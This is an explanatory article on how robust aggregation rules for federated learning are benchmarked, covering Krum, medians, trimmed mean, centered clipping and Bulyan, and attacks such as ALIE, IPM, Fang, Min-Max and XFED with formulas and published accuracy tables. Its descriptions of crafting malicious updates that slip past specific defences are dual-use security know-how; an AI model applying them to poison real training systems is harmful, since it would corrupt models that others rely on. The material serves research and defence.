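# How robust aggregation rules for federated learning are tested and compared

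## What is being compared in a test of robust aggregators?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends the change to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients and sends the updated model back. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks on such systems, lists uses including next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit ratings for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

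The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether a client computed its update correctly. A client with faulty hardware may send nonsense, and a malicious one may send whatever does the most damage. Researchers call both kinds Byzantine, after a 1982 problem in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan although some lie. A Byzantine client may send any update, and every other client is honest. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, the corruption fraction is f/n.

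An aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine the n updates into one. The usual rule is the mean. A robust aggregator is a rule designed to limit the influence of a minority of arbitrary updates, and there are now dozens. Comparative tests mostly rank them by the accuracy of the trained model. That accuracy is the result of a complete training run, so it depends on the data, the model and the attacker as well as the rule.

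### One round of training

In each round of training, the server sends the clients the current model, a list w of d numbers. Client i trains its copy on local data and uploads an update xᵢ, also a list of d numbers. The server then applies the aggregation rule F to x₁, …, xₙ and uses the result to change w.

What the clients do locally depends on the training algorithm. Under FedSGD, a client draws a small random batch of its data, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and sends that. The server takes a step the other way, with a step size η called the learning rate:

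w ← w − η · F(x₁, …, xₙ)

Under FedAvg, a client takes several such steps by itself and sends the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received. The server adds the combined difference to the old model:

w ← w + F(x₁, …, xₙ)

FedAvg needs far less communication than FedSGD. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) trained for 6,000 rounds with FedSGD but only 600 with FedAvg, where each client took 50 local steps per round. The choice also changes what the aggregator receives. A gradient from one small batch is noisy, and taking 50 local steps smooths out some of that noise but moves each client's model further towards fitting its own data.

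FedAvg normally draws a random subset of clients each round. Li and colleagues instead had every client take part in every round, because all the rules they tested assume that fewer than half of the incoming updates are malicious, and a random draw sometimes breaks that assumption. For example, if a server with 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, drew 5 at random each round, the Byzantine clients would hold a majority in about 7% of rounds, or more than 40 rounds in a run of 600.

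### Why the mean fails

One Byzantine client can control the mean completely. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this in one line. Suppose there are n clients and the attacker wants the server to end up with some vector U. The attacker subtracts the sum of the honest updates from n·U and sends the result, which makes the mean exactly U. The same attack works against any weighted average in which the attacker's weight is not zero.

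This version of the attack requires the client to know what the others sent. Without that knowledge, the client cannot make the mean equal a chosen vector, but it can still move the mean as far as it likes by sending a large enough vector.

### The rules that recur in the comparisons

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the same paper, keeps one client's update and discards the rest. The server scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score:

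s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

Restricting the score to near neighbours blocks an attack by two colluding Byzantine clients. If the score covered all the updates, one client could send a vector so remote that it drags the overall average away from the honest updates, and the other could send that average, which is the point with the smallest possible sum of squared distances.

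Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so the server wastes less of the honest clients' work. Blanchard and colleagues ran Krum m times, removing the selected update each time, and left open whether the server could safely take the m lowest-scoring updates at once. Most people take them all at once. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved that a slightly altered form of this version is robust, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) later gave upper and lower bounds on its worst-case error.

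The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each of the d coordinates separately. The trimmed mean also works one coordinate at a time, but the server drops the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. Because the middle values in different coordinates may come from different clients, the output is often a vector that no client sent. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules.

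The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the updates:

z = argmin Σ ‖z − xᵢ‖

The geometric median uses unsquared distances, so a distant vector pulls on it no harder than a near one. It has no closed-form solution, so the method in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), which many tests list as RFA, approximates it by repeated reweighted averaging (a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm). The method also allows clients to have unequal weights.

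Centered clipping starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's result, and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

An update within distance τ of v counts in full. If an update is farther away, the server shortens its difference from v to length τ, so a single client can shift the result by at most τ/n. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) introduced the rule in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* and found that one pass of the formula per round is usually enough.

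*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to address a weakness of rules like Krum that compare whole vectors. If honest updates differ by about σ in each of a million coordinates, the total distance between them is about 1,000σ. An attacker can put that entire distance into one coordinate and still be as close to the honest updates as they are to each other. To counter this, Bulyan applies a base rule, usually Krum, repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median.

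Cosine clustering compares updates only by direction. The server computes 1 − ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/(‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖) for each pair of updates, which is zero when the two point the same way. It then uses these distances to split the clients into two groups and averages the updates from the larger group. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) used the same measure to separate honest clients whose data came from different distributions, so a server that uses it against attackers may well exclude honest clients with unusual data. Because the measure ignores length, an attacker can also send a hugely inflated update in an acceptable direction. Li and colleagues addressed this with a variant, ClippedClustering, which first shortens any update longer than the median length seen so far.

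The same name can refer to different versions of a rule. The Krum and Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* count one more neighbour than the original versions, which raises the tolerance from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2. The Bulyan in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) selects n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values. With 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, it averages two values per coordinate, while the original averages four.

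### What the server must know in advance

Most of the rules need settings before training starts, and the most important is f.

| Rule | Settings | Limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | f | 2f + 2 < n (original); 2f < n (later version) |
| Multi-Krum | f and m | 2f < n, with m at most n − f |
| Coordinate-wise median | none | 2f < n |
| Trimmed mean | trimming fraction β | f ≤ βn, with β below 1/2 |
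| Geometric median | number of iterations, smoothing parameter | 2f < n |
| Centered clipping | radius τ, starting point, number of passes | proof covers f up to n/10 |
| Bulyan | f | 4f + 3 ≤ n |
| Cosine clustering | method of grouping | no proof; needs an honest majority |

With 20 clients, Bulyan's conditions allow at most 4 Byzantine clients, while the original Krum's allow up to 8. A test with 25% of clients corrupted therefore has to leave Bulyan out or run it outside its conditions.

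In an experiment, the experimenter knows f and can give the rule the exact value, but the operator of a real system has to guess it. If the guess is too high, the server discards honest updates, and if it is too low, attackers get through. Zhang and colleagues class the trimmed mean among the rules that need no bound on the number of attackers. This seems generous, because some Byzantine values can survive the trimming if βn is smaller than f. Only the coordinate-wise median has no settings, so comparing it with a rule that was given the true f is a little uneven.

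### A worked example

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for such tests, includes an example small enough to do by hand. Three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). The server should ideally recover their mean, (4, 5, 6). One Byzantine client sends the negative of that mean, (−4, −5, −6).

The plain mean of the four vectors is (2, 2.5, 3), which points in the same direction as the honest mean but is half as long. For the trimmed mean with f = 1, the server drops the smallest and largest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The first coordinate has the values −4, 1, 4 and 7, so the server drops −4 and 7 and gets an average of 2.5. The other coordinates average 3.5 and 4.5, giving (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). This result is 2.6 away from the honest mean, while the plain mean is 4.4 away.

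So the trimmed mean helps, but less than one might expect, because in every coordinate it removed the largest honest value along with the attacker's, and the average of what remained was too low. It helps much more when the attacker sends more extreme values. If the Byzantine client sends (−400, −500, −600), the plain mean becomes (−97, −121.25, −145.5), while the trimmed mean is still (2.5, 3.5, 4.5).

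A small change in Krum's definition changes its result on the same four vectors. With the original neighbour count, n − f − 2 = 1, each honest update scores 27, and Blanchard and colleagues' tie-break picks the lowest-numbered client, which sent (1, 2, 3). (Four clients are too few for the original guarantee.) With the later count of two neighbours, the middle update scores 54 and the other honest ones 135, so Krum returns (4, 5, 6), which is exactly the mean of the honest updates. This success is partly luck, because the honest vectors happen to be evenly spaced along a line.

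### Why some error always remains

No rule could remove the error in every case. Suppose three of four clients send 0 and one sends 1, and the server knows that one client is Byzantine. If the attacker sent the 1, the honest mean is 0. If the attacker sent one of the 0s, the honest clients sent 0, 0 and 1, and their mean is 1/3. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases. It has to answer 0, because the honest clients agree in the first case and no error is acceptable there, but that answer is wrong by 1/3 in the second case.

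Bareilles and colleagues turn this into a general measure. Their robustness coefficient is the largest possible value of

(squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean) / (average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean)

For any rule, the coefficient is at least f/(n − 2f), and it is finite only if n > 2f. In the example with 0 and 1, the squared error is 1/9 and the honest spread is 2/9. Their ratio is 1/2, which equals the lower bound for n = 4 and f = 1.

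The rules still have to be compared by experiment because the known bounds on this coefficient are too loose to rank them. With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas place Krum's coefficient between 1.5 and 8.7 and Multi-Krum's (with m = n − f) between 2 and 5.8, so the ranges overlap. The coefficient also describes the worst possible set of vectors, which may never turn up in training.

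The denominator of the coefficient, the spread of the honest updates, explains much of what happens in experiments. The more the honest updates differ, the larger the error a robust rule may make, even with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of honest clients who each send +1 or −1 at random. The expected average is 0, but the median and Krum must return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. They also trained models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after making each class half as frequent as the one before. Without any Byzantine client, models trained with rules based on the median and the geometric median stopped at 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they had learned only those two.

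### How uneven the clients' data are

How much honest clients disagree depends largely on how the experimenter divides the dataset. For independent and identically distributed (IID) data, the experimenter shuffles the dataset and splits it among the clients, so they all hold samples from the same distribution. For non-IID data, clients hold samples from different distributions, as real hospitals or phone users do.

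The most common artificial way to produce non-IID data is the Dirichlet split. For each class, such as pictures of cats, the experimenter draws one random share per client from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one, and divides the pictures accordingly. The shares are nearly equal when the parameter α is large and become more uneven as it shrinks, until a few clients get almost everything. Li and colleagues call their data non-IID after splitting it among 20 clients with α = 0.1, which left each client without any examples of some classes. Zhang and colleagues use the same term for data split with the milder α = 0.5, and they point out that a second, quite different way of splitting is also common.

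Pre-aggregation is meant to reduce the disagreement among updates before they reach the robust aggregator. González and colleagues' library offers four methods. Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the worked example, this turns all three honest updates into (4, 5, 6) and the Byzantine one into (1/3, 2/3, 1), and the trimmed mean then returns (4, 5, 6) without error. If the attacker's update were closer to the honest ones, it would be included in their averages and the result would no longer be exact. Bucketing shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of size s and passes on only the group averages. These vary less than the individual updates, but one Byzantine client corrupts the average of its whole group. With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and groups of two, up to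 5 of the 10 averages may be corrupted, and no rule is robust when half its inputs are corrupted. Static clipping shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length, and adaptive clipping recalculates that length from the updates themselves.

### The choices behind a test result

Anyone who designs a test has to fix the number of clients, the corruption fraction, the dataset and its split, the model, the training algorithm, the attack and the score. The last choice may sound trivial, but accuracy at the end of training, the best accuracy at any point and the lowest accuracy over several attacks are different quantities. Two studies that both used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, differed in nearly everything else:

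| Choice | Karimireddy and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 25 | 20 |
| Byzantine clients | 5, or 11 for one attack | 5 by default |
| Data split | IID | IID, and Dirichlet with α = 0.1 |
| Model | ResNet-20, a convolutional network | a compact convolutional transformer |
| Training | one gradient per round, with and without momentum | FedSGD and FedAvg |
| Attacks | four | five, one of them at two strengths |
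| Score | test accuracy | test accuracy |

(Momentum here means that each client sends a running average of its gradients, which damps the noise.)

Two papers may both report "Krum with FedAvg on non-IID CIFAR-10" without having run the same experiment. There are two versions of Krum and various non-IID splits, and the aggregation algorithm may not be FedAvg. Zhang and colleagues found papers that claim to use FedAvg but whose algorithm descriptions or code show FedOpt, a related algorithm in which the server applies its own learning rate, set to 1 in these papers.

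How well centered clipping performs in a test can depend on the strength of the attack. Karimireddy and colleagues found it the best rule in almost all their tests. It did especially well against inner product manipulation, in which the Byzantine clients send the mean of the honest clients' updates multiplied by −ε, and accuracy stayed very close to that of training without attackers. Li and colleagues tested the same rule against the same attack, using FedSGD and IID data. At ε = 0.5 the model reached 81.2% accuracy, about one percentage point below its accuracy with no attack. At ε = 100 it reached 8.8%, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes.

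We can't tell from the two papers alone why their verdicts differ, because the model, the number of clients, the corruption fraction and the training procedure all differed between them. Li and colleagues' own pair of results is easier to interpret because only ε changed, and that was enough to take centered clipping from nearly undamaged to useless.

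## How strong are the attacks used in these tests?

Most attacks in these tests have a strength setting, like the ε of inner product manipulation, and the experimenter chooses it. They also differ in how much the attacker has to know. These are the ones that recur, roughly from the simplest to the most elaborate:

| Attack | What a Byzantine client sends | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
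| Gaussian noise | random numbers, alone or added to its own update | nothing |
| Sign flipping | its own update, reversed | its own data |
| Label flipping | an update trained on false labels | its own data |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | the honest mean, shifted slightly in every coordinate | mean and spread of the honest updates |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | the honest mean times a negative number | mean of the honest updates |
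| Mimic | a copy of one honest update | that update |
| Fang attack (Stat-Opt, trim attack) | a step against the honest direction, sized to get past one rule | honest updates and the rule |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | the honest mean plus the largest change that stays within normal distances | honest updates |

The attacks are not ordered by how much damage they do. When Li and colleagues trained on IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD and the coordinate-wise median, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, while label flipping left it at 59.6%.

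### Attacks that use only the client's own data

Even the Gaussian noise attack differs between papers. Zhang and colleagues replace the whole update with random numbers that average zero. Li and colleagues add noise with a mean of 0.1 to the client's real update, which on average shifts every coordinate in the same direction, so the noise does not cancel out.

Under FedSGD, a sign-flipping client reverses the sign of the gradient it sends. Under FedAvg, Li and colleagues' Byzantine clients reverse each of their 50 local steps, which makes the attack much harsher. On IID CIFAR-10, the plain mean still reached 57.6% accuracy with FedSGD but only 10% with FedAvg.

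In label flipping, the client trains normally on false labels. With L classes numbered from 0, it changes label l to L − 1 − l, so in a ten-class problem 0 becomes 9. The attacker needs access to the training data but not to the training software. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, suggest why this attack is weak against the median. The false labels probably produce values on both sides of the honest ones in each coordinate, so the median hardly moves. An effective attacker puts all the Byzantine values on one side.

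### ALIE: a small push in every coordinate

Earlier attackers had sent vectors far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes can do more harm, because a robust aggregator does not remove them. In ALIE all Byzantine clients send the same vector. In each coordinate its value is

μ − zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' values. (Adding zσ works equally well.) The attackers want the largest z at which their value can still be the median. They first count how many honest clients they need on their side to make a majority:

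s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

Then they choose z so that about s honest values lie even further out than theirs:

z = Φ⁻¹((n − f − s)/(n − f))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, a majority is 11, so the attackers need 6 of the 15 honest clients to form one. This gives z = Φ⁻¹(9/15), or about 0.25. If the honest values are normally distributed, on average six of them lie below μ − 0.25σ, the value the attackers send, and nine lie above it. The five Byzantine values then take places 7 to 11 in the sorted list. The median of 20 values is the average of the 10th and 11th, so it equals the attackers' value. The plain mean moves only a quarter as far, by about 0.06σ.

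Krum also fails against ALIE. Let V be the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. The ALIE vector is close to this mean, so its squared distance from a typical honest update is only about 1.06V, while two honest updates are about 2.1V apart. A Byzantine update's score counts 13 neighbours, which are four identical copies at distance zero and nine honest updates, so the score is about 10V. An honest update's 13 neighbours are five Byzantine updates and eight honest ones, which gives a score of about 22V. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it returns the attackers' vector.

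A push of a quarter of a standard deviation would hardly matter in a single round, but it accumulates over many rounds because the attackers always push in the same direction, while the honest clients' random errors largely cancel. The honest clients' mean gradient also shrinks as training converges, but the noise does not, so late in training the push can be larger than the mean gradient.

An early version of Baruch and colleagues' paper uses a different formula for z, with (n − s)/n inside the quantile. For the same 20 clients, it gives z = 0.52, twice the value from the later formula, so two tests that both take z "from the formula" may use values that differ by a factor of two.

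### IPM: small enough to be accepted

Xie and colleagues started from a gap in what researchers had proved about Krum and the median. The proofs limit how far the aggregate can be from the honest mean. But the aggregate must also point in roughly the right direction for the model to improve, so its inner product with the true gradient must be positive. When the true gradient is short, a vector can be close to it and still point the other way.

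When every Byzantine client sends −ε times the honest mean x̄, the plain mean of all n updates becomes

((n − f(1 + ε))/n) · x̄

With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and ε = 0.5, the plain mean is 0.625 x̄, so the model still moves in the right direction but learns more slowly. The direction reverses once ε exceeds n/f − 1, which is 3 here. At ε = 100, the plain mean is about −24 x̄, which moves the model far in the wrong direction.

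Li and colleagues tested both strengths with exactly these numbers of clients. Using FedAvg and IID CIFAR-10, they measured the following accuracies, in percent:

| Rule | No attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 80.2 | 76.2 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.3 |
| Geometric median | 72.9 | 49.8 | 69.8 |

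At ε = 0.5, all four robust rules lost more accuracy than the plain mean. The geometric median lost 23 points, and the plain mean lost 4.

The mean includes every honest update at full weight, so a weak attack cannot outweigh them, but a robust aggregator may discard most of them and keep the attackers' vector. In an example from Xie and colleagues, each update is a single number. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three Byzantine clients all send −0.1. Because the Byzantine values are identical and close to the lowest honest ones, they get the best (lowest) Krum score, 0.0244 against 0.0304 for the best honest value. Krum therefore returns −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The plain mean of all nine numbers is 0.11, which is too small but has the right sign.

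The median fails for the same reason as under ALIE. At ε = 0.5, the Byzantine values are 1.5|x̄| away from the honest mean. The attackers' value tends to become the median in any coordinate where this distance is less than 0.25σ, or equivalently where |x̄| is less than about 0.17σ. The server then gets −0.5 times the honest mean in that coordinate, while the plain mean would have given it 0.625 times the honest mean.

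This also explains why Krum succeeded in an earlier test. Xie and colleagues point out that Blanchard and colleagues had tested it against attackers who sent the negative gradient, scaled up by a large factor. Krum easily rejects such long vectors. When Xie and colleagues ran the attack with 11 Byzantine clients out of 25, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10.

### Attacks that adjust to the honest updates

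A mimic attacker picks one honest client and has all Byzantine clients copy its update. No filter can tell the copies from the original. With 5 of 20 clients Byzantine, the copied client counts six times and makes up 30% of the plain mean. This should do little harm if all clients have similar data, but if the copied client's data are unusual, it biases the model towards them.

The Fang attack takes the sign of the honest mean in each coordinate and moves the opposite way by a fixed amount λ. The attacker chooses λ for a particular aggregation rule, and has to guess the rule if it is unknown. Against Krum, for example, the attacker runs Krum on its own clients' updates plus a crafted one and searches for a λ at which Krum selects the crafted one. If the search fails, the attacker adds more crafted updates and tries again.

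Min-Max and Min-Sum don't require the rule. The attackers send

x̄ + γp

where p is a fixed type of harmful direction, such as −x̄ scaled to length one, or the negative of the standard deviations. For Min-Max, they choose the largest γ at which their vector is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. For Min-Sum, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest client.

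If p is the negative of the standard deviations, both attacks differ from ALIE only in how they set the multiplier, which is γ here and z in ALIE. With 15 honest updates that are all about equally far from their mean, both limits allow a γ of about 1, four times the 0.25 that the ALIE formula gives. A single honest client with unusual data raises the limits further, so these attacks get stronger as the clients' data differ more.

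### Why one fixed strength is a weak test

Researchers have set attack strengths in quite different ways. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* used z = 1 for ALIE and ε = 0.1 for IPM, which is far from both of Li and colleagues' values for ε. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a new aggregation rule for a small group of institutions, reports that the z from the formula did too little damage with so few clients. It instead used a z slightly above 1, chosen by hand after checking how much it hurt training without any defence.

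Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained on IID CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, for which the ALIE formula again gives 0.25. Without attackers the model reached 88.5%. Under ALIE the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Rule | z = 0.25 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | 82 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
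| Trimmed mean | 72.7 | 36.4 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.8 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 87.4 |
| Geometric median | 48 | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Bulyan | 47.1 | 47.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 45.4 | 39.4 | 48.3 | 47.5 |

Centered clipping is the best rule by a wide margin at the attack strength the formula gives, but at z = 1.5 it is 37 points behind Multi-Krum. An experimenter who tested only one of these strengths would misjudge at least one of the two rules.

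Multi-Krum and Bulyan recover suddenly because the server goes from accepting all the Byzantine updates to accepting none once z is large enough. If we redo the earlier distance calculation for 25 clients, this happens at a z of about 1.3, where Byzantine updates stop having the better Krum score. This matches what Özfatura and colleagues observed, with every Byzantine client passing the selection at z = 1 and none at z = 1.5.

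The other rules have no such cliff. Centered clipping shortens a stronger push but leaves its direction much the same, so the effect still builds up from round to round. With the median, attackers can do harm even when the server never uses their values, because five extra values on one side are enough to change which honest value is in the middle. At z = 1, the median was an honest client's value in every coordinate, but accuracy was only 48.3%.

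González and colleagues' library, ByzFL, addresses the problem with two tuned attacks, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM. In each round, the program tries a range of strengths, runs the aggregation rule on each resulting set of updates, and keeps the strength for which

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖

is largest, where F is the rule under test and x̄ the honest mean. The simulated attacker therefore has to know both the rule and the honest updates. Every rule then faces a strength chosen for it, which is much fairer than using one number for all. Against the plain mean, Opt-IPM simply picks the largest strength it may try, while against Krum it has to stay small enough for Krum to accept the update.

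### Does the largest push do the most damage?

Maximising the displacement in each round does not necessarily minimise the final accuracy, because the distance above ignores direction and what happens in later rounds. Small errors that always point the same way add up, and can move the model further than larger errors that partly cancel because their direction changes each round.

Özfatura and colleagues' results for the trimmed mean allow a rough check. Suppose the honest values are normally distributed and the server removes the five largest and five smallest of the 25 values in each coordinate. The expected displacement then grows steadily with z:

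| z | Displacement, in standard deviations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 72.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 36.4 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 47.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 42.9 |

Under the same assumptions, 63% of the Byzantine values should survive the trimming at z = 1 and 27% at z = 1.5. Özfatura and colleagues measured 63% and 25%, so the approximation seems good enough here. A search for the largest displacement would choose z = 2 from this list, but z = 0.5 did more damage. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, but the gap between 36.4% and 42.9% is still a reason to doubt that the search finds the most harmful strength.

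The search also covers only one family of attacks. González and colleagues show a case in which the trimmed mean, combined with clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing, did well under Opt-ALIE but worse under two other attacks. Tuning the strength of ALIE does not reveal a rule's weakness to attacks in other directions.

### Attacks designed for one defence

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two tuned attacks on the trimmed mean. The tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, split among 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine. The attackers knew the rule and saw the honest updates. Stat-Opt, the paper's name for the Fang attack, moves against the sign of the honest mean. Dyn-Opt, from the same family as Min-Max and Min-Sum, recomputes a direction from the data in every round and searches for the largest γ that gets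 past the rule.

On the most uneven data split (Dirichlet, α = 0.1), the model reached 86% accuracy without attackers, 59% under Stat-Opt and 51% under Dyn-Opt. A paper that tested the trimmed mean only against Stat-Opt would therefore have reported accuracy eight points higher than one that used Dyn-Opt. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to Dyn-Opt's recalculation in every round. That is plausible, but the two attacks also use different directions, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

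An adaptive attacker also studies how a particular defence works. Defences that detect and remove suspicious clients have often looked excellent in their original tests and then failed against such attackers. With FLDetector, for example, the server predicts each client's next update from the client's past updates and the recent changes in the model, and it removes clients whose updates keep differing from the predictions. Khan and colleagues' attackers calculate the same prediction, add a harmful vector about as long as the usual prediction error, and send the result. Against this attack, FLDetector let malicious clients through in all but one of the settings tested, and in some settings it also removed honest clients.

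Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, used a similar approach to attack several newer defences that clip or filter updates, including centered clipping. They looked for the largest harmful change that would not trigger the clipping or filtering, and report that all the defences were vulnerable. Some of these attacks were backdoors, which leave general accuracy mostly intact, so their success can't be measured by a loss of accuracy.

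Designers of a rule can devise attacks on it themselves. Li and colleagues did this for their own rule, ClippedClustering, assuming an attacker who knows the rule and all the honest updates. The attacker first clusters the honest updates. It then turns the malicious update as far from the honest direction as it can while keeping it in the larger cluster, and gives it the greatest length that the clipping allows. Such an attack is specific to one rule, so a common benchmark would need a new one for every rule it includes. The comparison would again be unfair if some of these attacks were better designed than others.

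### How much can an attacker really know?

Many of these tests assume an omniscient attacker, who sees all the honest updates before sending its own. In a real system these updates go to the server, and a phone infected with malware has no obvious way to read what other phones send.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, also object to the assumption that attackers coordinate. Researchers often assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which means 200,000 phones in a system with a million. To agree on a common update in every round, these phones would have to exchange messages, probably through a central command server. Firewalls might detect the traffic, phones join and leave unpredictably, and the attack fails if someone shuts down the command server. If the clients are hospitals or banks, the attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks and stay unnoticed.

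*Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) questions whether attackers would know the aggregation rule, since an operator can keep it secret. If the rule never changes, attackers might still find it by trying different attacks and watching the model, so the paper suggests that the server draw a rule at random from a secret set in each round. An attack designed for one rule will then often face a different one. The expected damage becomes an average over the rules, whereas an attacker who knew the rule could always cause the maximum.

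These objections are reasonable, but limiting what attackers know seems to weaken them less than one might expect. Baruch and colleagues designed ALIE for attackers who see only their own clients' data. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates from a handful of clients. Özfatura and colleagues tested their own attack with and without knowledge of the honest updates and found that attackers with only local data did as much damage, and sometimes more. The estimates should get worse when clients' data differ, because the attackers' own data may then be unrepresentative.

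Mouri and colleagues propose XFED, an attack that needs no communication between compromised clients. Each compromised client computes an honest update from its own data and adds a harmful vector of a preset type. It uses the sequence of models the server has sent so far to work out how large the vector may be. It does not know the aggregation rule or see any other client's update. Mouri and colleagues report that, in tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

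That removes most of the objection about coordination, because the compromised clients all run the same program and whoever wrote it has already coordinated them. But the attacker still has to infect a large share of the clients. In the proposed scenario, malware spreads through malicious apps or compromised software updates. This has happened on phones before, but none of the examples cited was an attack on federated learning.

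Omniscient attackers are also worth keeping in the tests even if none will ever exist, because a guarantee against Byzantine clients has to cover the worst updates they could send, however they find them. Zhao and colleagues argue for a less informed attacker, but they define a robust rule as one whose error stays within a bound for any set of Byzantine updates. Tests with weak attackers provide little evidence about that bound. Omniscient attackers make it easier to find bad cases, and one bad case is enough to refute a claimed guarantee. Surviving these attacks is much weaker evidence for the guarantee, since the tests cover only a few kinds of attack.

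For an operator who wants to know what a real attacker could do to a phone keyboard, it seems better to test with a realistic number of attackers who are limited to their own data, as those in XFED are.

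## Which rules look best when all are tested alike?

Li and colleagues ran an early side-by-side test because the papers that proposed the rules had used different datasets, attacks and settings. They compared the plain mean with eight robust aggregators: the seven already described and AutoGM, a version of the geometric median that also computes a weight for each client. They tested every rule against noise, sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE, and IPM at two strengths, with 5 of 20 clients Byzantine.

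Besides the compact transformer on CIFAR-10, they trained a small two-layer network on MNIST, and for each dataset they tried FedSGD and FedAvg on IID and non-IID data. The CIFAR-10 results separate the rules more clearly. In this table the first number is the accuracy in percent without attackers, and the second is the average over the six attacks, calculated from the published figures:

| Rule | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, non-IID |
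|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.4 / 40.8 | 81.2 / 34.0 | 80.2 / 42.3 | 63.4 / 32.9 |
| Krum | 67.5 / 52.0 | 10.0 / 11.3 | 72.0 / 69.5 | 27.1 / 25.1 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 / 46.1 | 17.1 / 12.5 | 72.9 / 58.5 | 28.0 / 21.5 |
| AutoGM | 66.2 / 49.9 | 10.0 / 14.3 | 73.1 / 67.4 | 30.1 / 26.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 / 37.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 80.7 / 72.5 | 57.6 / 37.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 / 39.3 | 81.0 / 10.0 | 80.8 / 71.4 | 63.0 / 39.7 |
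| Centered clipping | 82.2 / 29.6 | 53.4 / 31.3 | 80.0 / 45.1 | 63.4 / 34.3 |
| Cosine clustering | 81.8 / 52.6 | 79.4 / 33.1 | 80.2 / 43.6 | 61.5 / 32.6 |
| ClippedClustering | 81.6 / 67.1 | 76.8 / 40.6 | 79.7 / 75.8 | 62.5 / 44.1 |

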